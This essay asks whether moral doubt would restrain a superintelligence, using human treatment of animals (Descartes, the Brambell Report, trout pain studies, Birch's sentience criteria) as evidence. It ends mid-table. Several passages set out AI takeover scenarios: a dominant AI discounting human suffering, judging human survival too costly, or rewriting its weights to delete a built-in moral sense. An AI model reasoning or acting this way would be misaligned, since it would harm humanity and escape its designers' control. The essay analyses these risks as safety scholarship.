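# Human treatment of animals as evidence of how a morally uncertain AI would treat humans

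## The claim that moral doubt restrains the powerful, and how to test it

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task. Writers on its risks often suppose that it would be a dominant agent, meaning that it could do as it liked with humans and they could not effectively resist. Many proposals for keeping people safe in that position depend on giving the system good values beforehand. A more modest hope is that a system unsure whether humans have moral status might leave them alone to be on the safe side. Beings have moral status if they matter morally for their own sake, so that harm to them counts as a reason against an act.

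Humans already hold this kind of power over other animals. They have also long disagreed about whether a fish or a crab is sentient, meaning that it can have good or bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain. How people have treated animals while in doubt is therefore evidence of how doubt affects the powerful. This evidence comes from only one species, and a superintelligence may differ from humans in ways that matter. Still, a claim about how powerful agents behave under doubt should fit those that have existed so far.

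### The hopeful argument

The hope runs in four steps:

1. A superintelligence is unsure whether humans matter morally.
2. If humans do matter, destroying them would be a grave wrong.
3. Sparing them would cost the superintelligence little.
4. So it spares them.

The conclusion follows only if an agent who sees that a small sacrifice would avoid a possible grave wrong will actually make that sacrifice. This is a claim about behaviour, and how humans treat animals is directly relevant to it.

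No published work seems to set out all four steps together. The closest is an open letter. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023) asks a future AI that neither loves nor hates humans to let them live. Most of its reasons appeal to the AI's self-interest. The AI might be inside a simulation that tests its intentions, or it might one day meet aliens who judge it by how it treated its makers. The moral reason is that there may be a universal morality the AI has not yet discovered, and it might value preserving biological life and preventing needless suffering. Elsewhere, the letter adds that keeping humans in their present condition would take a tiny share of the AI's resources. Together, these two passages come close to the argument above, but the letter never connects them, and it presents even the universal morality as something that could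 make human survival useful to the AI.

In *Epistle to the Successor*, Chakrabarti (2025) revised the letter and kept the plea about an undiscovered morality. Alexey Turchin's earlier *Message to Any Future AI* also made the point about what an AI would lose by sparing humans. It argues that the atoms in human bodies are worth extremely little to such a system, even less than the small benefit of keeping humans around.

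A related argument relies on strategic doubt instead of moral doubt. According to *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors*, a superintelligence that cannot rule out meeting other advanced civilisations might keep its creators alive as a hedge that takes few resources, because a stranger could see their destruction as a sign that the superintelligence is ruthless. The essay also quotes a remark by Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that such a system might share resources with humanity "to hedge against moral error", which is the hopeful argument from moral doubt. The distinction matters because the animal record can test moral doubt but offers little evidence about fear of unseen observers. Farmers had no reason to fear that some stronger party would punish them for how they kept pigs.

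In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes that designers could build a superintelligence to be humble about its own judgements, move in small steps and seek the approval of others before acting. He imagines one version viewing humans roughly as a nature lover views wild animals, valuing them as they are and not interfering. An anonymous commenter replied that this attitude is quite believable in an advanced AI and therefore dangerous, since it would leave the AI free to experiment on people or "manage" them.

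Schwitzgebel's proposal is about what engineers might achieve, so no fact about farms or fisheries could refute it. The four-step argument makes the broader claim that moral doubt alone restrains any powerful agent that has it. Humans are powerful and have such doubt, so their treatment of animals can test that claim.

### The answer from animals

The argument can be tested against history by substituting humanity for the superintelligence and animals for humans. People were unsure whether animals matter, and if animals do, confining and killing them by the billion is a grave wrong. In at least some cases, people could have spared animals with little sacrifice, so the argument predicts that people did so in those cases. If they did not, its unstated premise that moral doubt restrains the powerful failed for humanity, the only dominant agent whose conduct we can examine.

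Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented an early form of this thought at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argues that people could no longer forecast their own affairs once greater-than-human intelligence was created. Human extinction is one possible result, he writes, and perhaps not the most frightening one: "Think of the different ways we relate to animals." He then describes minds of roughly human ability that serve as components in larger systems, and some of these minds only process signals. Vinge's point is about power, and he does not mention doubt, so it becomes an objection to the hopeful argument only if one adds that humans had reasons to wonder about the animals they used. He also allowed that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one that evolution had shaped through competition.

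The longer version of the essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, adds a remedy that Vinge credits to I. J. Good, the statistician who in 1965 described machines that design better machines. Vinge calls it the "Meta-Golden Rule" and paraphrases it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." In a note, he says he could not find the source but clearly recalled hearing of the rule sometime in the 1960s. He found the idea wonderful, but said most of his friends did not believe it because it is hard to say what the stronger party would gain.

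People who write letters to future AIs know that the comparison with animals is awkward for them. Chakrabarti concedes that humans have not always treated weaker forms of life with moral care. He replies that humanity is a work in progress and that many people have opposed practices such as factory farming, but he calls this reply inadequate. Whether such opposition grew out of doubt, and whether it changed what happened to the animals, are factual questions.

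### Two kinds of doubt

People can be unsure whether animals matter in two ways. Doubt about sentience concerns a question of fact, such as whether a shrimp feels anything when it goes into the pan. Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral view is right. A cook who is certain that a pig feels pain may still not know whether, or how much, that pain should count against a person's dinner. A being has uncertain moral status if its standing is in question for either reason or both.

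Several philosophical works draw the same distinction between moral and factual uncertainty. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, discusses people who act from ignorance "whether factual or moral", and suggests that his principle of caution counts against many instances of killing and eating certain animals. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) treats decisions about AI systems as decisions under both normative and descriptive uncertainty. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) uses a case called Possible Person, in which the agent knows what is permissible and is unsure only whether the act would harm anyone, with a 10% chance that it would.

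The difference matters for any test because evidence affects the two doubts differently. An experiment on how crabs respond to injury can change a person's view of whether crabs feel pain, but it cannot show that their pain is a reason to stop eating them. Similarly, a superintelligence might map every nerve in the human body, conclude that people suffer, and still be unsure whether the suffering of creatures so much simpler than itself should affect its decisions.

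### A condition for restraint

The hopeful argument compares a possible wrong with a cost, and a little arithmetic keeps the comparison honest. Let p be the credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) that a being matters morally. Let h be the wrong done by harming it if it does matter, and let c be the cost of sparing it, in the same units as h. The agent should spare the being if

p × h > c.

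The formula adapts the expected value principle from *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (Sebo, 2018). That principle multiplies the probability that a being is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. Here p also reflects moral uncertainty.

If p = 0.1 and h = 100, the expected wrong is 0.1 × 100 = 10. An agent that would lose 2 by sparing the being (c = 2) should spare it, since 10 is more than 2. If the agent would lose 50, then under the same condition it should not spare the being, even though the being and the doubt are unchanged. The credence needed to justify restraint is c divided by h, which is 0.02 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

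The probability p combines doubt about whether the being is sentient with doubt about whether its suffering counts. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the being is sentient and a 0.2 chance that its suffering counts if it is, which makes p 0.1, as before. If science then proved that the being is sentient, p would rise only to 0.2 and the expected wrong to 20. This is still well short of 50, so the verdict would not change.

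The condition also explains why the hopeful argument attracts people. When h is very large, even a very small p is enough to meet it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) applies this reasoning to Emma, an imagined computer emulation of a human brain. Her developers subject her to an alignment process, and the paper argues that the expected harm is enormous even if the probability that such emulations have moral interests is only 1%. Destroying humanity would wrong billions of people, so by the same reasoning a superintelligence would need hardly any credence in human moral status to have reason to hold back.

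These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody can measure h, and people who try to estimate p for a strange kind of mind disagree even about how uncertain they should be. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) points out that some confidently rule out consciousness in language models while others consider the question open. The formula is useful for showing where restraint can fail.

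### Four ways for restraint to fail

Start again from the cheap case, where p is 0.1, h is 100, c is 2, and the agent should spare the being.

The agent may deny p. If it lowers its credence from 0.1 to 0.01, the expected wrong falls to 1 and it goes ahead with the harm. The evidence sometimes warrants a lower credence, but the agent may also lower it for convenience, which is hard to expose because there is no agreed value to compare the figure with. The agent's doubt may also end. One commenter on the letter by Miller and colleagues, writing as the AI, warned, "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long". The commenter meant uncertainty about whether humans might prove useful, but a superintelligence could also resolve its moral uncertainty and decide against humans.

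The agent may instead grant p but discount h, accepting that the being might matter but treating a wrong to such a lowly creature as minor. If it cuts h to a tenth of its value, the expected wrong is again 1. *Moral Extension Risk* describes a superintelligence that sees humans as an inferior form of sentient life, standing in the way of something better. Such a system could answer everyday moral questions much as people do, including whether it is worse to kick a puppy or kill a mosquito, and the discount would show only in cases people never thought to ask about. It might even have learned the discount from its makers. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* warns that people could not trust their own AI "if we had taught it that not all suffering matters".

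An agent can be entirely sincere about p and h and still decide against restraint because c, the amount it would have to give up, is too large, as it is when c is 50. Sparing humans may require a superintelligence to give up more than the handful of atoms Turchin has in mind. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* acknowledges that a system might see humans as a latent threat, for example because they could build a rival AI, and sparing them would then mean accepting that risk. In *Moral Extension Risk*, the agent would see itself as giving up moral value, since every year of delay looks like a loss if much better beings could exist in place of humans. Both examples show that the agent, not the weaker party, estimates c.

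Finally, the agent may do the calculation correctly and not act on it. Many people have eaten things they had concluded they should not eat. Philosophers disagree about whether a moral belief can motivate anyone by itself. David Hume's followers hold that learning about the world can show an agent how to satisfy its desires but should not change them, according to a post on Oxford University Press's blog (2015). If they are right, a superintelligence could believe that humans probably matter without having any desire that would lead it to act on that belief. *Against Coercion* (2026) adds that humans cannot quickly rewire their brains, but an AI in control of its own servers could rewrite its weights and might delete a built-in moral sense that got in its way.

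An agent may also fail by never asking whether a being can suffer, and so never weighing its interests. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* quotes the philosopher Jonathan Birch's framework, which counts this failure as reckless or negligent when there is a realistic possibility that the being can suffer.

### Levels of restraint

In practice, people often do something between sparing and not sparing, so a scale from 0 to 4 is more useful for comparing cases than the yes-or-no choice that "spares" seems to imply in the hopeful argument.

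| Level | What changes | An animal example | The human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A fishery works as before | The AI clears inhabited land |
| 1 | The agent acknowledges possible sentience | An official report grants that the fish may feel pain | The AI grants that people may suffer, and clears the land |
| 2 | The use continues by a milder method | Crews stun the fish before killing them | The AI kills people painlessly |
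| 3 | The agent limits the use | A law closes some waters or bans some kinds of catch | The AI takes some land and leaves people the rest |
| 4 | The use ends | The fishery shuts down | The AI leaves people alone |

The scale records what happens to the weaker party but not why. A government might close a fishery because it pities fish or because the stock has collapsed, and both closures count as restraint until someone separates the causes.

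The last column shows how much the hopeful argument requires. Levels 1 and 2 are real changes in conduct, and moving an industry from 0 to 2 would be an achievement for a reformer. But an AI that treated humans this way would still kill them, though with an apology and more gently. Only levels 3 and 4 would keep people alive, and it is disputed whether a slight kindness towards weaker beings would be enough to bring a superintelligence that far.

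### Two rival predictions

If moral doubt restrains the powerful, we would expect people to treat an animal better as the evidence of its sentience grows stronger. We would also expect them to treat animals with strong evidence of sentience better than those with weak evidence when sparing them requires about the same sacrifice. The rival prediction is that people treat animals gently when this requires little sacrifice and stop when it requires a lot, whatever they know about the animal.

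The predictions differ in only two of the four possible combinations of evidence and cost, so only cases with those two combinations are of much use in testing the claim.

| | Restraint is cheap | Restraint is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong evidence of sentience** | Both predict restraint | Evidence view: restraint. Cost view: little or none |
| **Weak evidence of sentience** | Evidence view: little or none. Cost view: restraint | Both predict little or none |

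An agent that followed the condition p × h > c exactly would spare animals less often when the cost was higher, so the same pattern in people does not show that they ignore the doubt. A failure to respond to anything else would show it. One test is to hold the cost steady and see whether conduct changes as the evidence improves. Another is to look at how large a cost people accept. Someone who grants a credence of 0.1 and refuses a cost of 2 is either behaving as though h were no more than 20, whatever figure they would give if asked, or is not moved by the conclusion at all.

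The hopeful argument could partly survive even if the cost view is right. Its third step holds that sparing humans would require little sacrifice, and an agent that decides by how much it must give up may spare them for that reason. But humans would then be safe only as long as the sacrifice stayed small, and moral doubt would contribute little to their safety. Neither prediction can be tested on people who never doubted. If those who boiled crabs or penned pigs sincerely put p at zero, their behavior is not evidence about the effect of doubt.

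## Checking that the doubt about animal minds was real and known

We can test the claim that doubt restrains the powerful only on people who were in doubt, so we first need to know what informed people believed about animals at the time and whether others could have known that the question was unsettled. Some denied that animals feel, some were unsure, and some accepted that animals feel but thought their suffering unimportant or did not know how much it should count.

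### Descartes and the animal machine

The French philosopher René Descartes (1596–1650) famously held that animals are machines. As Hatfield explains in *Animals*, most earlier philosophers saw a wide gap between humans and other animals because they thought only humans could reason. But they generally accepted that animals had sensations. Descartes argued that an animal's movements follow from the arrangement of its organs, just as a clock's movements follow from its wheels and weights. He believed that thought requires an immaterial mind, and he saw no sign of one in animals.

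In private, Descartes was less certain that animals do not think than his reputation suggests. In 1641 he claimed to have a proof of this, which nobody had refuted. But on 5 February 1649 he wrote a more cautious letter to the English philosopher Henry More, translated in Cohen (1936), *Descartes and Henry More on the Beast-Machine*. He still maintained that nobody could prove that animals think, but he conceded that nobody could prove they don't, because the human mind cannot see into theirs. He thought it more probable that they don't, because no animal had ever used true language and it seemed to him likelier that worms, gnats and caterpillars move like machines than that they have immortal souls.

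Descartes had made a similar concession in a 1646 letter to the Marquess of Newcastle, reproduced in Appalachian State University's *Descartes on the significance of language*. He wrote that since animals have organs much like ours, one may conjecture that they have thoughts of a far less perfect kind. He found this unlikely, because an animal that thought as we do would have an immortal soul, and he could not believe that of an oyster or a sponge.

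So Descartes thought it unlikely, but not impossible, that animals think. He nevertheless told More that his view absolved people "of any suspicion of crime, however often they may eat or kill animals". He reached this conclusion without considering how grave the wrong would be if he were mistaken, which an agent applying the condition p × h > c from the previous section would have had to consider.

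Scholars disagree about whether Descartes's doubt about animal minds extended to feeling. He told Henry More that he did not deny animals sense, insofar as it depends on the bodily organs. Cohen takes this to mean purely physical, unconscious sensation, and cites a letter of 1640 in which Descartes wrote that pain exists only in the understanding and that animals have just the outward movements that accompany it. Hatfield also reads him as denying that animals feel. John Cottingham argues in *Brute to the Brutes* that the phrase "beast-machine" is misleading, since Descartes thought human bodies worked mechanically too. In Cottingham's view, nothing Descartes said about machines or thought committed him to denying that animals feel. *Descartes on Animals* (Harrison 1992) supports this reading.

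The dispute affects what we can learn from Descartes's conduct. He dissected living, conscious animals, usually dogs, according to La Fondation Droit Animal's *Animal Welfare*. If he thought they might feel pain, he went ahead despite his doubt, but if he was sure they felt none, the dissections are not evidence of how people act when in doubt.

Nicolas Malebranche, a French priest who took up Descartes's philosophy, is a clearer case. He denied sentience outright, writing that animals eat without pleasure and cry out without pain. This belief was also useful to his theology because, as Harrison explains, if animals cannot suffer, nobody can blame God for letting innocent creatures suffer. The philosopher Pierre Bayle remarked that some people kept the doctrine only because of this advantage to the faith. If Bayle was right, they kept their credence in animal sentience low because a higher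 one would have been awkward, which is one way restraint can fail.

### More's reply

More greatly admired Descartes but called this doctrine "deadly and murderous". He described a hungry dog that steals a scrap and slinks away with its head lowered, as if it knew what it had done. When Descartes made language the test of thought, More pointed out that babies cannot speak for months, yet nobody concludes they have no minds. Descartes answered that babies are of the same nature as adults, whereas animals never grow up to show any certain sign of thought.

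More also saw that even if Descartes could explain all animal behaviour mechanically, this would show only that nobody can prove animals have souls. It would not show that they have none, as Descartes himself admitted. More wrote that he was anxious for the fate of living creatures.

Descartes and More agreed that nobody could prove whether animals have minds, but Descartes took the lack of proof as permission to go on killing them, while More took it as a reason for care. People had the same disagreement about battery hens in the 1960s and about trout after 2003.

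People outside philosophy also debated whether animals have minds. The naturalist John Ray argued that animals' cries show that they suffer, and that the Bible would have no reason to condemn cruelty to animals if they were machines. Cohen quotes a French abbé, Claude Joannet, who wrote in 1770 that people were still publishing on both sides, and that animals prompted people to talk about the question almost every day, especially in the country. Educated Europeans who ate meat in those years could easily have known that the question was open.

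### From Bentham to the behaviourists

The best-known sentence on animals in modern philosophy expresses no doubt that animals are sentient. In a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that what matters is whether animals can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk, and he took it for granted that they can suffer. In the same footnote he approved of killing them for food, arguing that they do not dread the future and that a butcher can give them a quicker death than nature would.

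His contemporary Immanuel Kant is the standard example of someone who accepted that animals feel but denied that this mattered for the animals' own sake. He taught that people should be kind to animals because cruelty to them hardens a person towards other people.

Charles Darwin removed much of the remaining reason to deny that animals, or at least mammals, have feelings. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) he wrote that animals plainly feel pleasure and pain, and he traced human emotions back to theirs. But he also defended experiments on living animals, because he thought physiology could not advance without them. Since he believed the harm was real, his example is evidence of how people treat animals when sparing them would mean giving up something valuable, but it reveals little about how people act when they doubt that animals can suffer.

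In the early twentieth century, behaviourists excluded the question of what animals feel from science. The American psychologist John B. Watson argued in 1913 that psychology should study only what an observer can see and measure, which ruled out private experience in people as well as rats. A behaviourist could decline to discuss whether a rat felt a shock without denying that it did, and could run experiments for a whole career without forming a view on how likely the rat was to be in pain. This failure to ask is no evidence of how people behave once they do ask.

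### The Brambell Report

In 1965, a British government committee brought feelings back into the discussion of farm animals. The government had set up the committee, led by the zoologist Rogers Brambell, partly in response to Ruth Harrison's book on intensive farming, *Animal Machines* (1964). The committee thought any animal should be free to stand up, lie down, turn around, groom itself and stretch its limbs (Brooke, *Fifty years of the Five Freedoms*, 2015). Its definition of welfare covers mental as well as physical wellbeing, and requires anyone assessing welfare to consider the scientific evidence about animals' feelings (quoted in Duncan, *A scientific assessment of welfare*, 1973).

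The committee did not doubt that farm animals feel. In *Professor Brambell's Address to the Society for Veterinary Ethology*, Brambell (1967) said there were sound anatomical reasons to accept that domestic animals and birds have the same kinds of sensations as people. He quoted a footnote to the report by the neurologist Lord Brain, who could see no reason to grant minds to other people and deny them to animals. It was still hard to judge how much a given animal suffered under a given system. Farmers often cited growth and egg production as proof of contentment. Brambell replied that active people also put on weight when they have to keep still, and do not take it as a sign of happiness.

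In the terms of the condition for restraint, p was high and the doubt was about h, the size of the wrong.

Brambell thought this doubt was no reason to wait. He said he often heard from people with an interest in delay that nobody should interfere with farming until science had proved that animals suffered. He called this "absolute nonsense". Nobody can measure another person's suffering either, he said, and parents with a child in pain act on their own judgement of how bad it is. For the same reason, his committee had urged "a beginning" on safeguards while admitting that normal behaviour was still imperfectly understood.

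The government looked at the same gaps in knowledge and reached a different conclusion. Hansard (1966), the official record of Parliament, shows that Fred Peart, the agriculture minister, accepted in his reply that existing law did not protect farm animals well enough. But he did not think he could make farmers spend heavily on buildings to meet the committee's standards, because the committee had admitted that they rested on judgement and might soon need revising. He said that, in general, research had to come before any comprehensive set of legal standards, and that the government could not undertake to pay for that research.

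Peart promised compulsory rules on a few matters, such as iron in manufactured calf feed and the docking of pigs' tails, and codes of practice for much of the rest. Breaking a code would not be an offence in itself, though it could count against a farmer on trial for causing unnecessary suffering. Peart thought too little was known about sows kept tethered or in narrow stalls even for a code. He cited both doubt and expense, so we cannot tell from his statement alone which of them kept him from going further.

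Official doubt about whether farm animals feel did not last. Compassion in World Farming's *Stop* recounts that in 1997 the members of the European Union described animals as "sentient beings" in a binding protocol to the Treaty of Amsterdam. Jonathan Birch writes in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) that he has met very few people who can sustain doubt about the sentience of mammals such as cats, dogs and rats. Today's treatment of pigs is therefore evidence about people who are unsure how much animal suffering matters, or who have decided that it matters little. It tells us almost nothing about how people act when they doubt sentience itself. For that, we need animals whose capacity to feel is disputed among informed people.

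### The trout experiments

Whether fish feel pain is disputed, because it is hard to tell whether a fish has pain or only nociception. Pain is an unpleasant experience, while nociception is the detection of injury by nerves and the body's response to it. A person under anaesthetic can have nociception without pain.

In 2003 Lynne Sneddon, Victoria Braithwaite and Michael Gentle published two studies of rainbow trout. In one they identified nociceptors, the nerve endings that respond to injury, on the trout's head. They then injected bee venom or acetic acid into the lips of some fish and harmless saline into others. The fish given venom or acid breathed faster and took longer to start feeding again. Some of these fish rocked from side to side, and the fish given acid rubbed their lips on the gravel.

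A sceptic could say that all of these were reactions to the injury itself. The other study, *Novel Object Test* (Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle, 2003), tested whether an injury would also change how a fish responds to something unrelated. Trout normally keep away from unfamiliar objects. The researchers trained 30 of them to come to a feeding ring when a light went on, to make sure they were behaving normally. They then anaesthetised each fish and injected its lips with acid or saline. Half an hour later, they watched the fish for five minutes, lowered a tower of toy bricks into the tank about 10 centimetres from its head, and recorded for 15 minutes how close it stayed to the tower. They did this five times, an hour apart.

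Ten fish saw a new object each time, ten saw an object they already knew, and ten saw new objects after an injection of morphine, a painkiller. In each group, five fish had received acid and five saline. The table gives the average share of time the fish spent close to the object and well away from it.

| Condition | Within 5 cm: saline | Within 5 cm: acid | Beyond 10 cm: saline | Beyond 10 cm: acid |
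|---|---|---|---|---|
| New object | 2% | 32% | 77% | 20% |
| Familiar object | 28% | 36% | 22% | 33% |
| New object, with morphine | 11% | 13% | 58% | 44% |

The saline fish avoided the new object and breathed faster when it appeared. The acid fish did neither, and Sneddon and colleagues inferred that the injury was taking up most of the fish's attention. When given morphine, the acid fish avoided new objects almost as much as the saline fish did, and nearly stopped rocking and rubbing. The researchers concluded that trout met the criteria scientists then used for animal pain: suitable nerves, harmful effects on body and behaviour, learning to avoid the stimulus, and responses too complex to be simple reflexes.

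The design is clever because a reflex in the lip cannot explain why a fish would ignore a plastic tower. But each group had only five fish, and some of the statistical tests counted five trials on each fish as 25 independent results, which they were not. Morphine also dulls fear. Saline fish given morphine approached the new object sooner than saline fish without it, so the drug did more than relieve any pain. The researchers also acknowledged that the acid fish may already have been breathing as fast as they could, which would explain why the object did not make them breathe faster.

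### The sceptics

James Rose, a neuroscientist at the University of Wyoming, attacked the study of venom and acid in *A critique of the paper*. He argued mainly that complex behaviour does not show consciousness. People with severe damage to the cerebral hemispheres may grimace, cry out and struggle when injured, without being aware of the injury. He also argued that conscious pain in humans depends on regions of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, and that fish have no neocortex and nothing that serves the same function.

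He also thought the trout had reacted surprisingly little. He estimated that the injections were equivalent to injecting 100 millilitres of liquid into a human lip, yet the fish fed again in less than three hours. Fish that received saline or no injection took about an hour and 20 minutes to feed again. He asked why the venom had not made the fish rub their lips if rubbing was a sign of pain.

Sneddon and colleagues answered an earlier version of the brain argument by pointing to birds, whose brains are also very unlike ours and in which many studies have found signs of pain. Rose's point about behaviour is harder to answer. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a 2022 paper that Grilo (2026) reposted on a discussion forum, Georgia Mason and Michelle Lavery note that animals without a working forebrain, and people who are unaware, can show many of the responses that researchers have counted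 as signs of feeling, including some that weaken after a painkiller. Mason and Lavery look for better evidence in working memory and more demanding kinds of learning. If they are right, the 2003 results leave open whether trout feel anything.

Rose was closer to denial than to doubt, since he called it improbable that fish could be conscious. He held that those who claimed fish feel pain had to prove that fish are consciously aware. Nobody can prove this for any creature that does not speak, as Brambell had recognised. Rose added that people are still responsible for the welfare of fish, because stress can damage a fish's health whether or not the fish feels it.

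Other people treated the scepticism as permission. When Rose, Arlinghaus and colleagues (2014) published *Can fish really feel pain?*, a British newspaper announced that anglers were "finally off the hook". Practical Fishkeeping's *Don't say fish can't feel pain* objected that the review was more ambiguous than the headlines. Ten years later, 20 scientists restated the sceptical case in *Reasons to Be Skeptical about Sentience and Pain in Fishes* (Diggles, Arlinghaus and colleagues, 2024). They agree that fish welfare is important, but want scientifically validated criteria before governments regulate it. The Global Seafood Alliance, an industry body, publicised their argument in *Study lists 10 reasons to be skeptical about sentience and pain*. According to Faunalytics' *Do Fish Feel Pain?*, sceptics also argue that classifying fish as sentient would harm people. This argument is about harm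 to people, so stronger evidence that fish feel pain would not weaken it.

Birch instead treats the doubt as a reason for caution. He thinks there is strong evidence that fish are sentient, yet he refuses to call sceptics "sentience deniers" because he regards the uncertainty as genuine. He concludes from the case of Kate Bainbridge that nobody should presume sentience is absent where it could realistically be present. Bainbridge lay unresponsive for about five months while her carers presumed she was unconscious. When she could communicate again, she described the pain and fear of having her airway suctioned.

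The public could follow this debate. Sneddon's findings made news far beyond the laboratory and unsettled fly fishers, as Air & Space's *Ouch* reported. The Australian Museum's *Do Fishes Feel Pain?* tells readers that the question is still undecided. An angler who has seen none of this may have no doubt to act on. Governments, fishing bodies and fish farming companies can hardly claim to be unaware of the doubt, so their conduct since 2003 is a fair test of how doubt about sentience affects what people do.

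### The two declarations and opinion in 2026

Scientists have twice issued joint statements about which animals are conscious. In one, the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness (2012), a group of them stated that many other animals, including all mammals and birds, have the brain structures that generate consciousness. *Sentience in aquatic animals*, by the campaign group Animal Ethics, interprets this to mean that such animals can feel pain and pleasure, which goes further than the declaration did.

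The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024) states that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all other vertebrates and in many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. It adds that ignoring this possibility in decisions that affect the animal is irresponsible. For fish and invertebrates, the declaration therefore acknowledges doubt publicly and treats it as a reason for care.

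People choose whether to sign a declaration, so the number of signatures does not measure expert opinion as a survey would. For fish, there is a rough count. After the neuroscientist Brian Key argued in 2016 that fish do not feel pain, more than 30 commentaries appeared, and Brown found only three that supported him. Commentators also choose whether to take part, but the imbalance fits other evidence. *Considering animals' feelings* (Broom, 2016) states without reservation that all vertebrates have pain systems, while several of the sceptics of 2024 had already been arguing their case for years. As of 2026, most specialists who take part in the debate seem to think fish probably feel pain, while a persistent minority does not accept that anyone has shown it.

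| Date | Animals | State of the evidence | Prevailing belief among informed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1640s to 1770 | All | Everyday behaviour, anatomy, lack of language | Open dispute: Malebranche denied feeling, Descartes conceded that nobody could disprove thought, More and Ray defended the animals |
| 1789 to 1870s | Mammals above all | Observation, then common descent | Accepted feeling; disagreed about how much it counts |
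| 1913 to 1960s | Laboratory animals | Much data on behaviour, none on feeling | Behaviourists declined to ask |
| 1965 to 1967 | Farm mammals and birds | Nerves and senses like ours; little research on confinement | Accepted feeling; doubted how much particular systems hurt |
| 2003 | Fish | Nociceptors, lasting changes in behaviour, response to morphine | Divided |
| 2026 | Mammals and birds | Strong | Acceptance, with very few dissenters |
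| 2026 | Fish | Substantial, but its meaning is disputed | Most specialists in the debate think pain likely; an organised minority doubts it |
| 2026 | Octopuses, crabs, insects | Thinner, and uneven between groups | Many accept a realistic possibility; doubt is widespread |

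## How a precautionary framework turns doubt into duties

An agent can use the condition p × h > c only if it has some idea of the numbers, but nobody can measure how likely a crab is to feel pain or how wrong it would be to hurt one. A precautionary framework is a procedure for deciding what protection to give a being before anyone has settled whether it is sentient. It breaks the decision into steps that a government, a fishing company or any other powerful agent could follow. The most developed framework is Jonathan Birch's. He proposed a first version in 2017, led a 2021 review that applied a second version, and set out the full theory in *The Edge of Sentience*.

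### The 2017 proposal

Environmental policy has long used a precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty about a serious threat is not a reason to postpone affordable measures against it. Birch (2017) adapted this rule to animals in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* and divided it into two parts, BAR and ACT.

BAR requires statistically significant evidence of at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one species of an order, a biological group of related families. Under ACT, lawmakers should protect every animal in an order that meets this standard. For example, the decapods are an order of about 15,000 species, including crabs, lobsters and shrimps, so one sound experiment on one kind of crab could bring them all under animal welfare law.

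Some commentators thought this required too little. Woodruff (2017), in *Scientific uncertainty and the animal sentience precautionary principle*, argued that the standard was so low that lawmakers might draw conclusions the evidence didn't support. Mallatt (2017), in *Shoring up the precautionary BAR*, wanted at least one more indicator. Others thought it required too much. Heather Browning worried that it would exclude many of the animals for which people want a precautionary rule. Rachael Brown (2017), in *Not statistically significant, but still scientific*, described a species that BAR would leave out because no single result is statistically significant, even though several weak lines of evidence agree.

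Birch amended both parts in his reply, *Refining the precautionary framework* (2017). He allowed protection to extend to an animal's evolutionary relatives, and he accepted that a single indicator may sometimes warrant urgent research instead of immediate protection.

### The eight criteria

The British government commissioned *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) from the London School of Economics (LSE). The review drew on more than 300 studies of decapods and cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses).

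In 1991, a working party drew up a list of criteria with vertebrates in mind. One item required receptors for opioids, but an invertebrate might control pain with other chemicals. Another required a response like a human's, but a reflex can satisfy that. A person who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away before feeling any pain. The new list, which started from the 1991 one, has four criteria about the nervous system and four about behaviour.

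| | Criterion | What the animal must have or do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nociceptors | It has nerve endings that respond to injury or the threat of injury |
| 2 | Integrative brain regions | Parts of its brain combine information from different senses |
| 3 | Connections | Nerve pathways link the nociceptors to those brain regions |
| 4 | Response to painkillers | Painkillers or similar drugs, or chemicals its own body makes, change its reaction to injury as they would if they eased pain |
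| 5 | Trade-offs | It weighs a threat against a reward and decides flexibly |
| 6 | Self-protection | It tends, guards or rubs the injured part of its body |
| 7 | Associative learning | It learns to link harm with a neutral signal, or learns new ways to avoid harm |
| 8 | Valuing pain relief | When injured, it seeks out a painkiller, for example by choosing it over food |

No single criterion proves sentience. An octopus's severed arm still pulls back from forceps and acid, so nociceptors can work without the brain. Simple associative learning seems to happen unconsciously in people. The reviewers found criterion 8 especially persuasive, because an animal that works to get a painkiller behaves as though it wants relief. As a check on the list, they noted that laboratory rats would satisfy all eight criteria and that jellyfish would not convincingly satisfy any.

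### From evidence to grades

The reviewers stated how confident they were that each group of animals met each criterion. "Very high" confidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt, and "high" means the reviewers were convinced but some room for doubt remained. "Medium" means they had concerns about the reliability of the evidence. "Low" means there was little evidence either way, so it does not imply that the animals lack the trait.

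The reviewers graded the evidence by counting only the criteria they had high or very high confidence that the animals met. Seven or eight amount to very strong evidence of sentience, five or six to strong evidence, three or four to substantial evidence, and two to some evidence. With one or none, sentience is unknown, or unlikely if good studies have shown that the other traits are absent. The reviewers thought the law should treat animals as sentient if they meet five or more criteria. With three or four, they thought it could still be reasonable to do so, for instance because close relatives have a higher grade.

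The next table applies this to octopuses, true crabs, nautiluses and two kinds of shrimp, penaeid and caridean. Penaeids include the whiteleg shrimp, a common farmed species that shops sell as king prawns. Carideans belong to a separate branch of the decapods.

| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Caridean shrimps | Penaeid shrimps | Nautiluses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Very high | High | High | High | High |
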